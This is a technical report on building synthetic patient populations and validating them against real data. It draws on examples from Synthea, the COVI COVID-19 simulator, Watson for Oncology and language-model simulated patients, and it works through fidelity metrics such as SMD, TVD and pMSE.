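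*SPEW* (2017), a project to build synthetic populations for many countries, explains that without a survey, the method assumes the characteristics are independent. In the example, 70% of each age group would then own a phone. *SPEW* also found that most countries lacked published totals for small areas, so even the easy part of the method was impossible there.

Fitting also cannot create a combination that is missing from the seed, because zero times any multiplier is still zero. If the survey has no woman over 80 who lives alone and speaks Inuktitut, the town will have none either. Rare combinations that do appear may rest on very few people. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) reports that after fitting, a small fraction of the survey respondents can carry almost all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,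 which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of a community's ten respondents carries half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 3.6. The paper's alternative is to fit a probability model to the totals and sample new people from it. This produces the missing combinations, but nobody has observed them, so a validator would still want real data on those people.

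Synthetic populations also go out of date. In *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic people built from one year's data with real data from later years, using eight attributes such as age, household size and number of cars, and found that the match got worse over time. Refitting the old records to later totals helped most, but only when the researchers had those totals for all eight attributes, which a developer forecasting a population would rarely have.

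### Adding disease and behaviour

The fitted population begins as a list of people with no medical events. Synthea's developers add illness through modules, the flow charts described earlier. Each module consists of states, such as being healthy, ill, at the clinic or on a drug, with delays and probabilities for moving between them. The probabilities can depend on a resident's characteristics, and one module can store a fact, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, for other modules to use. Two diseases are therefore linked only if somebody has written a rule linking them. Similarly, if no rule mentions a community, its members fall ill and recover like everyone else of the same age and sex.

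Synthea generates each resident's history separately, so residents cannot infect one another. For an infectious disease, developers need an agent-based model, in which simulated people (agents) meet. *COVI-AgentSim* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2020) describes the model the COVI team built for Montreal in the first year of the pandemic.

Its agents follow the 2016 census in age, sex and occupation. Gupta and colleagues gave them medical conditions such as diabetes, asthma and heart disease at national rates for their age and sex. They placed the agents in households of one to five people, and some of those over 65 in senior residences. They also assumed full employment, so every agent between 17 and 65 had a workplace or a school.

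How often agents meet depends on contact matrices, which list how many people of each age group a person typically meets in a day. Gupta and colleagues took matrices for Canada that other researchers had projected from contact surveys and demographic data. They adjusted these to Montreal's age structure and rescaled them to a 2020 survey of the city. Homes, workplaces, schools and other places have separate matrices. Meeting lengths came from a survey in California.

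When an infectious agent spends at least 15 minutes within two metres of a susceptible one, the simulator calculates the chance of infection in two steps:

λ = (r · Sₐ · Aₛ · Bₙ / Ī) × V

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

V is the infectious agent's viral load added up over the length of the meeting. Sₐ is the other agent's susceptibility, which depends on age. Aₛ depends on whether the infectious agent has no, mild or severe symptoms, and Bₙ depends on the place, with homes riskier than most. Ī scales for the average number of daily interactions, and r is a parameter the researchers adjust to speed up or slow down the whole epidemic. The exponential keeps the probability below 1. If λ is 0.1, the chance of infection is 9.5%, and doubling the length of the meeting raises it to 18.1%.

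An infected agent then follows a course of illness. Symptoms begin about five days after infection, and viral load peaks 0.7 days before they do. More tables set the probability of each symptom at each stage. The probability of a cough, for instance, is 60% when symptoms start and 90% at the height of the illness. Agents can also catch colds and flu, so a cough does not always mean COVID-19.

A wrong assumption would harm a predictor most in these tables, and one of them appears to contain a clear error. In the simulator, flu causes aches but COVID-19 never does, even though muscle aches are a common symptom of COVID-19. A predictor trained on these agents would learn to treat aches as evidence against COVID-19, and this would help it score well in the simulator.

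Behaviour was the hardest part to base on data. The app could put an agent on one of several levels, from normal contacts to full quarantine. Gupta and colleagues had survey figures for contacts after the spring lockdown, but nothing on how people would respond to milder advice. They assumed that each level cuts contacts half as much as the next stricter one, and they acknowledge that no research on users was available to support this.

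### Calibrating the simulator

Some of a simulator's parameters cannot be looked up, so the developer adjusts them until the output resembles real data. *Generative Models* (Sankaran and Holmes, 2022) describes a simple method for this, called approximate Bayesian computation. The developer draws many sets of parameters from plausible ranges, runs the simulator with each, and compares a summary of the output, such as weekly hospital admissions, with the real figure. The developer keeps the sets whose output falls within a chosen distance of the real figure, and the spread of these sets shows how uncertain the parameters remain. A small distance gives more accurate estimates but rejects most runs. If each run takes hours, the developer can instead fit a fast statistical approximation of the simulator to a few runs and search that.

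Sankaran and Holmes also warn that quite different scenarios can produce indistinguishable outputs. Suppose that in one version of a simulator, an infectious person meets 16 people a day and infects each with a probability of 1%, while in another the person meets eight and infects each with a probability of 2%. Both versions produce 0.16 infections a day, so a developer could calibrate both perfectly to case numbers without learning which is right. But if an app persuades the person to avoid four meetings a day, it prevents 0.04 infections a day in the first version and 0.08 in the second.

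Gupta and colleagues compared seven statistics from their simulator with published figures. The simulated values are averages over ten runs with 3,000 agents each.

| Quantity | Simulator | Published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from infection to symptoms | 5.5 | 5.8 | −5% |
| Days until infectious | 3.4 | 2.3 | +46% |
| Days until recovery | 18.9 | 14 | +35% |
| Days between one infection and the next | 4.3 | 4.0 | +9% |
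| Contacts per day | 16.4 | 13.4 | +22% |
| Share of transmission before symptoms | 0.56 | 0.44 | +28% |
| Share of transmission without any symptoms | 0.23 | 0.29 | −22% |

The two largest gaps are probably not real. The simulated agents recover about 14 days after their symptoms begin, and adding the five days before symptoms gives 19. The 2.3 days also appear to be counted backwards from the first symptoms, and the simulated figure counted that way is 2.1. Someone checking a table like this should first establish that each pair of numbers measures the same thing.

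The gap in daily contacts varied by only about 0.1 between runs, so chance does not explain it. But the published figure of 13.4 comes from a 2008 survey in Europe and may be the wrong target for Montreal. The gap in transmission before symptoms matters more for COVI, whose main attraction was that it could warn people early. In the simulation, 56% of transmission happens before symptoms instead of 44%, so early warnings could prevent more infections.

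These seven numbers result from many rules acting together, not from parameters the researchers set directly, so the rough agreement is some evidence that the simulator is realistic. But Gupta and colleagues adjusted the simulator to bring such statistics close to the literature, and figures used for tuning cannot also serve as an independent test.

Gupta and colleagues also compared simulated hospital admissions and deaths with real data from the first wave in Quebec. They ran the simulator ten times with 30,000 agents for 100 days and plotted the results as shares of the population next to the real curves. The curves lie close together, but the researchers report no measure of the remaining error and cover only the period after the lockdown began. The deaths agree partly because Gupta and colleagues had set the death rates for each age group from Quebec's public health data. They describe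 the real data as Montreal's in one place and Quebec's in another, which matters because the first wave hit Montreal much harder than the rest of the province.

### Testing sensitivity

Calibration leaves many parameters uncertain. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher changes a parameter and reruns the simulator to see whether it affects the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues ranked four options for contact tracing, including no tracing, and checked whether the ranking held. They varied the share of infected people who never develop symptoms from 0 to 100% and, in separate runs, the share of the population infected at the start from 0.1% to 12.8%. The ranking stayed much the same.

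This supports the limited conclusion that the ranking does not depend on either of those two numbers, at least when the other parameters stay at their chosen values. A stable ranking gives little information about the size of the benefit. The two numbers also do not include the assumption with the least evidence behind it, which is how people respond to milder advice.

They also varied the number of agents, since small simulated cities might behave differently from large ones. Runs with 2,000 to 10,000 agents gave similar results, but runs with 1,000 differed. For the overall epidemic, this justified using 3,000 agents in most experiments.

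Changing the parameters of one simulator cannot reveal a mistake in its structure, so repeating the experiment in a simulator that somebody else wrote is a stronger test. In *Effectiveness of probabilistic contact tracing in epidemic containment*, Muntoni, Mazza and colleagues (2023) used three COVID-19 simulators in which a few people cause many of the infections, as happened in reality. These super-spreaders have unusually many contacts in OpenABM, arise from simulated movements around a real city in StEM, and carry more virus in Covasim. All three simulators can produce realistic variation in the number of people each person infects.

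The mechanism greatly affects what a tool trained on the data can learn. A phone can count contacts, so a predictor trained in OpenABM could learn to recognise a likely super-spreader. In Covasim a phone can't detect the cause, so the predictor could learn much less. Muntoni and colleagues found that their methods, which calculate each person's probability of infection, beat ordinary contact tracing in both Covasim and StEM for the same number of tests. An earlier study that they wrote with other researchers found an advantage in OpenABM too. Results from three simulators are better evidence than any number of runs in one, but they still assume that everybody uses the app, and the simulators may share other mistakes.

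### Communities that these checks could not tell apart

Gupta and colleagues' agents differ in age, sex, occupation, household and medical conditions, but they have no recorded ethnicity, income or language. Comparing the simulator with real data therefore could not show whether it was right about a poor neighbourhood, a racialised community or people who speak neither French nor English. Even with complete hospital data broken down by ethnicity, there would have been no matching groups of agents to compare.

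The citywide curve can also look right when errors in different neighbourhoods cancel out, as in the North and South example. If the simulator produces too many hospital admissions in one neighbourhood and too few in another, a predictor trained on the output will underestimate the risk in the second.

Several of the rules described above make this kind of error likely. Nobody is out of work. Households have at most five people, which leaves out many three-generation families. The chance of owning a smartphone depends only on age. The contact matrices also vary only by age, so a cashier and a programmer who are both 35 have the same exposure outside their workplaces. Each simplification is reasonable for an average epidemic curve, but together they remove much of what made the pandemic worse for some communities than for others.

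Remote communities raise a different problem, because Gupta and colleagues calibrated the simulator only to Montreal and its province. They note that a user can simulate another region by supplying a new file of ages, household sizes and habits. This changes the population but leaves the disease rules and most of the behaviour unchanged, and someone would have to check the output against data from that region.

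Even if the agents had been given more labels, small communities would have been hard to study because they have so few members. In a run with 3,000 agents, a community with 2% of the population has 60 members. Six agents are infected at the start, and in 89% of runs none of the six would belong to that community. A developer who wants to study it needs far more agents, or runs that deliberately include more of its members.

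The COVI team saw part of the risk. *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* proposes using census data to check, once the app was in use, whether prediction errors were related to a neighbourhood's income or racial makeup. If they were, the team would give examples from disadvantaged communities more weight in training. But simulated examples without income or race labels cannot be reweighted this way, so the remedy would have required real users' data or a different simulator.

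### Training a predictor on simulated people

The COVI team used the simulator as a source of training data for a neural network that would run on each user's phone. An example in the data consists of what one agent's phone could know on one day: age, sex and medical conditions if the user had entered them, recent symptoms and test results, and anonymous risk messages from phones nearby. The target is how infectious the agent really was on each of the last 14 days. No real dataset contains that quantity, because nobody measures a person's infectiousness every day, whereas a simulator computes it for everyone. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over those days:

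L = average of (true infectiousness − predicted infectiousness)²

The team ran the simulator 240 times and obtained about ten million examples. They trained the network on 200 runs and used the other 40 for validation, which here means choosing the best version of the network. Keeping whole runs apart was sensible because agents in the same run share an epidemic and their records are closely related. For the same reason, the ten million examples contain much less variety than ten million independent ones would. The 40 validation runs came from the same simulator, so they could not reveal its mistakes.

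To make the network less dependent on any one version of the simulator, the team drew new settings at random for every run. Researchers in robotics call this domain randomization. They train a robot in many simulated rooms with different lighting and friction, in the hope that the real room will fall somewhere within the range. These are some of the ranges that the COVI team used:

| Setting | Range |
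|---|---|
| Share of the population using the app | 30–60% |
| Share infected at the start | 0.2–0.6% |
| Scale of contacts and movement | 0.3–0.9 |
| Chance of failing to report a symptom | 10–60% |
| Chance of reporting a symptom falsely | 0.01–0.1% |
| Chance of ignoring the app's advice | 1–5% |
| Chance of breaking quarantine after a positive test | 1–3% |

Domain randomization helps only with factors someone thought to vary, and only within the chosen ranges. The range for reporting symptoms is wide, so the network should cope with forgetful users, but the range for ignoring advice is too narrow to include a community where a third of people go to work against advice because they cannot afford to stay at home. None of the eleven published settings gives COVID-19 patients aches, so all 240 runs share that error, and more runs would have repeated it.

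The app's advice also changes the data that the app later receives. If it correctly tells someone to stay at home, that person has fewer contacts, other phones get different messages, and the epidemic spreads differently. Data from an epidemic without the app would therefore be a poor guide to an epidemic with it. But the team needed a trained network to simulate the app's effects, and they needed simulated data to train the network.

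They solved this by retraining the network iteratively. In the first set of runs, the app based its advice on the agents' true infectiousness, with random noise added to imitate an imperfect predictor. Without the noise, the advice might have stopped the disease early, and the training data would have included too few of the epidemics that occur under a weaker predictor. They trained the network on these runs, then generated new runs in which the trained network gave the advice. They trained it further on the new runs and repeated the process.

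Three rounds gave a good balance between performance and the amount of computation. One of the two network designs improved in every round, while the other, more flexible design stopped improving after the second and seemed to be overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the training data. Iterative retraining deals with the changes that the app causes inside the simulator, but not with the differences between simulated and real people. A network retrained three times on the same simulator may adapt even more closely to its peculiarities.

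### Cases that doctors write

Experts can also write hypothetical patients one at a time, which gives them complete control over each case. The best-known example is Watson for Oncology, a system that IBM sold to hospitals to recommend cancer treatments. The medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM presentations from 2017 and reported on them in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). According to the presentations, doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system on hypothetical patients, with 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases were needed.

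The presentations list several unsafe recommendations. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, the system suggested a drug whose label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this happened in testing, not with a real patient, and the documents mention no harm to patients. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" and pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year.

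The hospital also had a serious argument for inventing patients. Its developers had started with historical cases, but cancer treatment changes fast, and old records predate the latest drugs. Invented cases can reflect current practice and include treatments that the hospital seldom used, but they also contain the opinions of the people who wrote them. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor whom STAT interviewed, wanted evidence that the cases represented real patients at all.

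Later comparisons suggest how widely doctors in other countries share those opinions. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises several. Watson's recommendations matched those of a panel of doctors in India in 93% of breast cancer cases. The figure was 76% in a review in Thailand, where differences were often due to regional guidelines, and 79% in China, where the main reason for disagreement was cost. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a Chinese study of stomach cancer in which agreement was only 54.5%.

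These figures measure agreement with local doctors, who may sometimes have been wrong. The invented cases explain only part of the disagreement, because real records from the same New York hospital would have trained the system on the same expensive treatments and American guidelines. Invented cases make the problem worse because they reflect the preferences of one or two people rather than the practice of a whole hospital. Anyone who uses them should at least record who wrote each case and have doctors from the communities concerned write some of them.

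### Patients played by language models

A language model can turn a written case into a conversation. The developer gives the model a case sheet with a medical history, symptoms and perhaps a personality, and the health tool questions the model as it would a real patient. This method produces thousands of dialogues at little cost, and it can test whether the tool asks sensible questions as well as whether it reaches the right diagnosis.

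The symptoms in these conversations come from the case sheet, so they share its flaws. If the sheet comes from the Mila patients, their symptoms were drawn independently, and fluent dialogue doesn't correct that. If the sheet leaves something out, the model has to make it up, with the same risk of stereotypes as when it generates tables.

How the patient speaks depends mostly on the model and its instructions. If the developer only prompts the model, as most biomedical studies do, nothing ensures that the wording matches how any particular community describes illness. A developer can ask for an elderly farmer with little schooling, but the model may produce a stereotype.

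Simulated patients are also likely to report their symptoms more completely than real ones. Suppose a case sheet lists five symptoms. A real patient might mention two of them, call one by another name and forget the rest until asked. A model given the whole list may name all five in its first answer, in textbook terms. A symptom checker trained on such dialogues learns little about how to elicit information from patients, which most disadvantages those who find it hardest to describe their symptoms in medical language.

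A developer can check for this before training anything. With consent, they can record real consultations in each community, write a case sheet for each patient, and have the model play the same cases. They can compare how many symptoms the real and simulated patients mention unprompted, how often they give vague or contradictory answers, and which words they use for the same complaint. A few dozen consultations per community would be enough to reveal large differences, though not to show that the simulated patients are realistic in every respect.

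## Comparing the synthetic population with the real one

A validator compares the synthetic records with data on real people. It makes sense to start with the quickest tests, since a population that fails those needs repair before anyone runs the rest. The validator can look for impossible records first, then compare single variables, pairs of variables and larger combinations, and finally train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones.

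### Impossible and implausible records

Nobody leaves hospital before arriving, and no newborn weighs 40 kilograms. The validator writes down rules like these with a doctor's help and counts the records that break them. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, define a constraint violation rate for this purpose. They work at the FDA, though their method is not FDA policy. For N synthetic records:

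violation rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if record sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the maximum, a record that breaks several rules counts only once.

The rules should come from medicine, not from the seed data. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, point out that a seed dataset may contain no men with breast cancer. A synthetic man with breast cancer would still be valid, whereas a woman with prostate cancer would not. In their own demonstration, Kahaki and colleagues took the rules from the reference data, counting a violation whenever a feature of a synthetic tissue image, such as its average brightness, fell outside the range in the reference images. They found violation rates of about 1–5% for individual features. The reference set had only 16 images, so some of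 the images counted as violations may be realistic.

Deleting records that break the rules can reduce a small community's share of the dataset if the generator makes more mistakes with that community's records. Passing this test is also weak evidence that the dataset is representative, because one made up entirely of healthy 40-year-old men would pass.

### Single variables

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations:

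SMD = (mean_real − mean_synthetic) / √((s²_real + s²_synthetic) / 2)

Here s is the standard deviation. If average blood pressure is 130 in the real data and 126 in the synthetic data, and both standard deviations are 20, the SMD is 0.2, which some researchers write as 20%. For a yes-or-no variable, the variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of "yes" values in the real and synthetic data.

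The SMD compares only averages. If the average blood pressure of real patients is 130, and half of the synthetic patients have a reading of 110 and the other half 150, the SMD is zero, although no synthetic patient has a reading near 130. The SMD can also be small when a rare condition is badly under-represented. If a disease affects 1% of real people and 0.5% of synthetic ones, half the expected cases are missing, but the SMD is only 0.06.

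Total variation distance (TVD), which Andrey and colleagues used on the census data, compares the whole distribution:

TVD = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The sum runs over all categories, and pᵢ and qᵢ are their real and synthetic frequencies. The result is the share of synthetic people who would have to change category for the two distributions to match. TVD treats all such changes alike, so moving a patient from the 60–64 age band to 65–69 counts as much as moving them to 20–24. It also barely changes when a rare category disappears from the synthetic data. Pezoulas, Tachos and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Blueprint (SDB)*, supplement TVD with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the values have to move, and category coverage, which is the share of real categories that appear at least once in the synthetic data.

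Missing values need their own comparison. If doctors order a blood test only for their sickest patients, a missing result suggests that a patient is less sick, and a predictor can learn from that. According to Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) in *OmniSynth*, most fidelity measures ignore missing values or drop incomplete records. One of their remedies is to treat each combination of missing fields as a category and use TVD to compare how often each occurs in the real and synthetic data.

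### Pairs of variables

Suppose that 30% of real people smoke, 20% have diabetes, and 12% smoke and have diabetes. The synthetic data have the same overall rates of smoking and diabetes, but only 6% of the synthetic people smoke and have diabetes.

| Group | Real | Synthetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, has diabetes | 12% | 6% | −6 |
| Smokes, no diabetes | 18% | 24% | +6 |
| Doesn't smoke, has diabetes | 8% | 14% | +6 |
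| Doesn't smoke, no diabetes | 62% | 56% | −6 |

The SMD and TVD are zero for each variable alone, but the TVD over the four groups is ½ × (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.12.

In the real data, 40% of smokers (12 of 30) and 11.4% of non-smokers (8 of 70) have diabetes, a risk ratio of 3.5. In the synthetic data, both rates are 20%, so the ratio is 1. A predictor trained on the synthetic records would learn no association between smoking and diabetes.

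With more variables, validators usually average the errors over all pairs, and the average can hide the loss of a relationship between two variables. In this example, the correlation between smoking and diabetes falls from 0.33 to 0. If the dataset has ten variables and the other 44 correlations are reproduced exactly, the average error in the correlations is 0.007. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the measures. They damaged copies of two real health datasets in known ways and checked whether each score fell. One form of damage was meant to disrupt the relations between pairs of variables, but the score based on average differences in correlation hardly moved.

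Escudié and colleagues' benchmark shows how misleading an average can be on real health data. The team, based mainly at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, fitted seven models to four datasets, which ranged from 4,175 measurements of shellfish to 2.5 million US census records. The most relevant dataset held a million cases from the German cancer registries. Each case included the diagnosis twice, as a full code and as the three-character group that the full code must start with, so a record in which the two disagree is impossible.

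| Model | Average error over pairs | Real pairs of values covered | Records with mismatched codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivSyn (tables of counts) | 0.0000 | 94% | 0.08% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 0.0006 | 94% | 1.07% |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.0015 | 92% | 21.13% |
| PGM (graphical model) | 0.0020 | 97% | 93.48% |
| TableDiffusion (diffusion model) | 0.0028 | 45% | 24.93% |
| CTGAN (GAN) | 0.0031 | 98% | 46.41% |
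| GReaT (language model) | 0.0073 | 73% | 0.00% |

The models are listed in order of average error, which is the mean difference between real and synthetic frequencies over all combinations of two values. PGM reproduced the frequencies of each individual variable to four decimal places, but 93% of its records had mismatched codes. It also gave 8% of its patients a cancer that their recorded sex rules out. It still ranks fourth because averaging over so many combinations makes almost any error look small. The two diagnosis codes alone have 60,048 possible combinations, nearly all of which should be empty.

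GReaT had the highest average error, but it was the only model with no impossible records in any of the team's three checks. The comparison is a little unfair to GReaT because it was so computationally demanding that the researchers trained it on only 10,000 records and generated the same number. A sample of that size is bound to miss many rare combinations.

Rankings like this also depend on tuning. Escudié and colleagues tried 250 settings for each of the other six models on the cancer data. With every model at its default settings, TabDDPM would have had an error of 0.0475 and ranked sixth instead of second. The team also effectively switched off the privacy noise in the models that offer it, so a hospital that needs differential privacy cannot assume that PrivSyn would do as well.

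### Larger combinations

Even if every pair of variables matches the real data, combinations of three or more can be wrong. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for older patients with kidney disease. The combinations soon become too numerous to check individually, so validators measure distances between whole records.

Precision and recall for generated data work this way. (In diagnosis, the same words have a different meaning.) For each record, let r be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own dataset, with k often set to 3 or 5. For m synthetic records y and n real records x:

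precision = (1/m) × number of y that lie within r(x) of at least one real record x

recall = (1/n) × number of x that lie within r(y) of at least one synthetic record y

A generator with low precision produces kinds of patients who do not resemble any real ones, and one with low recall leaves out some kinds of real patients. Escudié and colleagues use simpler versions of these measures for pairs of categories, which are easier to explain to people without statistical training. Their coverage is the share of real combinations that appear in the synthetic data, and their "invented" score is the share of synthetic records with combinations that never occur in the real data. In the cancer data, CTGAN covered 98% of the real pairs but also produced many false ones, while GReaT produced no false pairs but missed a quarter of the real ones.

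Precision and recall don't measure whether groups occur at the right frequencies. In the smoking example, all four groups appear in both datasets, so both scores are a perfect 1. A generator that copies its seed data also gets a perfect score. The results depend on how the validator measures distance, such as how many years of age count as much as a difference in blood group. A real record far from all others can have such a large radius that implausible synthetic records fall inside it. *TopP&R* (2023) proposes a more robust way to estimate the region that the real data occupy.

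### A classifier that tries to tell them apart

The last test pools equal numbers of real and synthetic records and trains a classifier to tell which are synthetic. The validator then scores it on records that it did not see in training. Its AUC is the discriminator score:

AUC = P(score of a random synthetic record > score of a random real one) + ½ × P(equal scores)

For this test, 0.5 is the ideal result and 1 is the worst. The propensity score p̂ᵢ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that record i is synthetic, and a common summary is its mean squared error:

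pMSE = (1/N) × Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

N is now the total number of records, and c is the share that are synthetic, here one half. The pMSE ranges from 0 to a maximum of 0.25, and it is 0 if the classifier cannot distinguish synthetic records from real ones and so every p̂ᵢ is 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the classifier. A logistic regression on the smoking data with one term for smoking and one for diabetes would predict 0.5 for everyone, because the marginals match, and the synthetic data would pass with a pMSE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Adding a third term for having both would raise the AUC to 0.58 and the pMSE to 0.006. Those values are still low for data that have lost the association between smoking and diabetes. A pMSE means little without a comparison, and here two random samples of 1,000 people from the same population would give about 0.0004.

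A powerful classifier, by contrast, can detect differences that don't matter. If nurses round blood pressure to the nearest ten and the generator doesn't, the classifier can identify most synthetic records from the last digit, and the AUC will be close to 1 even if the data are fine for training. The validator should check which variables the classifier relies on before drawing a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that some classifier-based scores were unstable under controlled conditions, and suggest that such scores may partly reflect the measure itself rather than data quality.

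### Comparing images

Images have no columns to compare, so the validator must first convert them into numbers, such as texture measurements or the output of a pretrained neural network. Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, 101 reported an automated assessment of image quality and only 50 had people look at the images.

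Visual inspection alone is not enough to validate synthetic images. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) reports that a non-expert inspected 500 synthetic mammogram pairs, each meant to show one breast from two angles, and judged 94% of them consistent. But when the researchers scored how well the outlines in the two views agreed, the distribution of scores differed clearly from that of 2,500 real pairs (p < 10⁻¹⁹). This is evidence of a difference, but with samples this large, even a difference too small to matter can produce a tiny p-value.

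Kahaki and colleagues plotted image features as points and measured how far the regions covered by real and synthetic images overlapped. With US mammograms as the reference, the overlap was 0.76 for a generator trained on images of Swedish women and 0.41 for one trained on images of Vietnamese women. The Swedish generator was a diffusion model and the Vietnamese one a GAN, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the population and how much to the method.

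A method published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2026 combines statistics with computational topology, the study of shape and connectedness by computer. Topological methods typically raise a brightness threshold in steps and count the separate regions and holes in the image at each one. This can detect structure that averages miss, such as a network of tissue that has broken into pieces. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) reports that Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and her colleagues tried the method on synthetic mammograms and real patient data across different radiation doses. They want a trial with synthetic images to reach the same conclusion as one with patients, which is a more useful standard than general resemblance. The announcement gives no sample sizes or error rates, including how often the method passes a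 bad dataset, which a validator would most want to know.

William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a team that developed a statistical test, used it to find systematic gaps between real and synthetic medical images, and then designed a transformation that brings the synthetic images closer to the real ones. A correction like this is likely to improve the score it was designed around, so anyone who makes one should check the corrected images against new real scans and with a different measure.

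### Choosing the reference data

All of these tests compare the synthetic data with a set of real data, and the choice of that set determines what a good score means.

| Reference | What a match supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | The generator fits its input | Has the same gaps as the input, and rewards copying |
| Held-out real data from the same source | The patterns hold beyond the seed records | Has the same gaps as the seed data |
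| Census | Communities have the right sizes | Contains little about health, and developers often build the population from it |
| Health survey | Health and behaviour match the general population | Small samples, refusals and inaccurate answers |

Suppose half of a region's people live in the South, but only 10% of a hospital's patients do. The TVD between the hospital's records and the region is then 0.4 for this variable. A generator that perfectly reproduces the hospital's records has a TVD of 0 from the seed data and 0.4 from the region. In general:

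TVD(synthetic, target) ≥ TVD(seed, target) − TVD(synthetic, seed)

If the seed data are 0.40 away from the target population and the synthetic data are 0.05 away from the seed data, the synthetic data are at least 0.35 away from the target. A close match with biased seed data therefore means that the synthetic data have inherited the bias, and is no evidence that they represent the target population.

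Escudié and colleagues compared each synthetic dataset with the same records they had used to fit and tune the model. This is reasonable for ranking generators by how well they reproduce a registry, but a model that copied the registry would have ranked first. Held-out real data help to detect copying. If the synthetic records are much closer to the records used to fit the model than to held-out records from the same source, the generator has probably memorised some patients' records.

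The reference also has to describe the same kind of people or images as the synthetic data. Kahaki and colleagues compared two sets of simulated head scans with real scans of patients who had received a contrast agent, which makes arteries appear bright. One simulated set had no contrast agent, so its near-zero similarity to the real scans is unsurprising. The other set included contrast but scored almost as badly (a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match), which is more worrying. The simulated heads were all variations on a single digital model, while the real scans came from 1,800 cases and scanners from at least five manufacturers.

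### Testing Synthea against public statistics

Because Synthea uses no patient records, validators have to compare its output with outside statistics. Chen and colleagues noted that the close match on age and sex in their 2019 study may reflect the census data that went into the simulator. Their stronger test used four clinical quality measures, which health authorities publish to show how well hospitals and insurers care for patients. They included blood-pressure control and deaths after a flare-up of lung disease, and Synthea did badly on both.

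Synthea did better on colorectal cancer screening, with a rate of 68.7%, compared with 69.8% nationally and 77.3% in Massachusetts. (The paper's abstract gives the synthetic rate as 63%. The paper also has two figures for the looser count of lung-disease deaths, 5.7% in the text and 4.7% in a table.) The researchers suggest that Synthea is good at modelling whether patients receive a service and poor at modelling what happens afterwards. None of the 207 synthetic patients who had a hip or knee replacement suffered a complication, compared with 2.9% of real patients. At the real rate, about six of the 207 would have had one, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. Synthea also greatly overstated obesity, with 63% of synthetic adults obese, compared with 23% in the state.

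The real Massachusetts rates for screening and blood pressure came from nine insurers' Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover people over 65, while the synthetic rates covered a much wider age range. The age difference could explain a gap of a few percentage points, but not the difference between 0% and 74.5% with controlled blood pressure.

Wagner and Blacketer, in *Evaluating Synthea*, later tested version 2.7 by comparing about 1.16 million synthetic Californians with census data, state hospital statistics and disease rates from the CDC, the US public health agency. They rated a match as very close if the SMD was below 8%, moderate if it was 8–30% and poor if it was higher. The SMD was 1.9% for sex and averaged 3.6% across counties for the prevalence of coronary heart disease. For high blood pressure it averaged 8.9%, with large gaps in some counties. Hospital admissions matched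 moderately well except in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, when the SMD was 34%.

They describe the match more favorably than some of their results justify. They call the match on race moderate, but the SMD was 34% for white people and 53% for people in the "other" group, both poor by their own definition. The average SMD for birth year was 7.8%, just inside the "very close" band, but this excludes the oldest group, which had an SMD of 117%. That group made up 2% of real Californians, and by the usual formula, an SMD of 117% would mean it made up about 45% of synthetic ones. This is hard to believe, so they may have used a different formula, but they do not say which.

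An SMD of 3.6% for heart disease could also hide a larger relative error. If the true prevalence were 5%, Synthea would have left out about 15% of patients with the disease. Wagner and Blacketer did not check outcomes such as blood-pressure control or deaths after admission, so their results do not show whether Synthea's developers had fixed the faults that Chen and colleagues found.

### Setting a pass mark

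No agreed pass mark exists. *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026) collects rules of thumb from open-source software and companies that sell synthetic data. Under these rules, a similarity of 0.90 or more is excellent, 0.80–0.89 is good and anything below 0.60 is poor. If similarity is 1 minus the TVD, the pair of smoking and diabetes scores 0.88, which is good. Averaging this with the perfect scores for the two single variables gives 0.96, which is excellent, even though a predictor that needs the relation between smoking and diabetes could not learn it from this dataset.

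One reason for the lack of agreement is that scores from different datasets are not comparable. They change with the number of variables, bin width, sample size and, for images, the features the validator chose. Another reason is that the datasets have different uses, and *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) argues that developers should adapt the measures to each dataset's purpose. Kahaki and colleagues also doubt that universal thresholds are appropriate. They have not finished studying how their scores relate to the performance of tools trained on the data, and until that relationship is known, any threshold is largely arbitrary.

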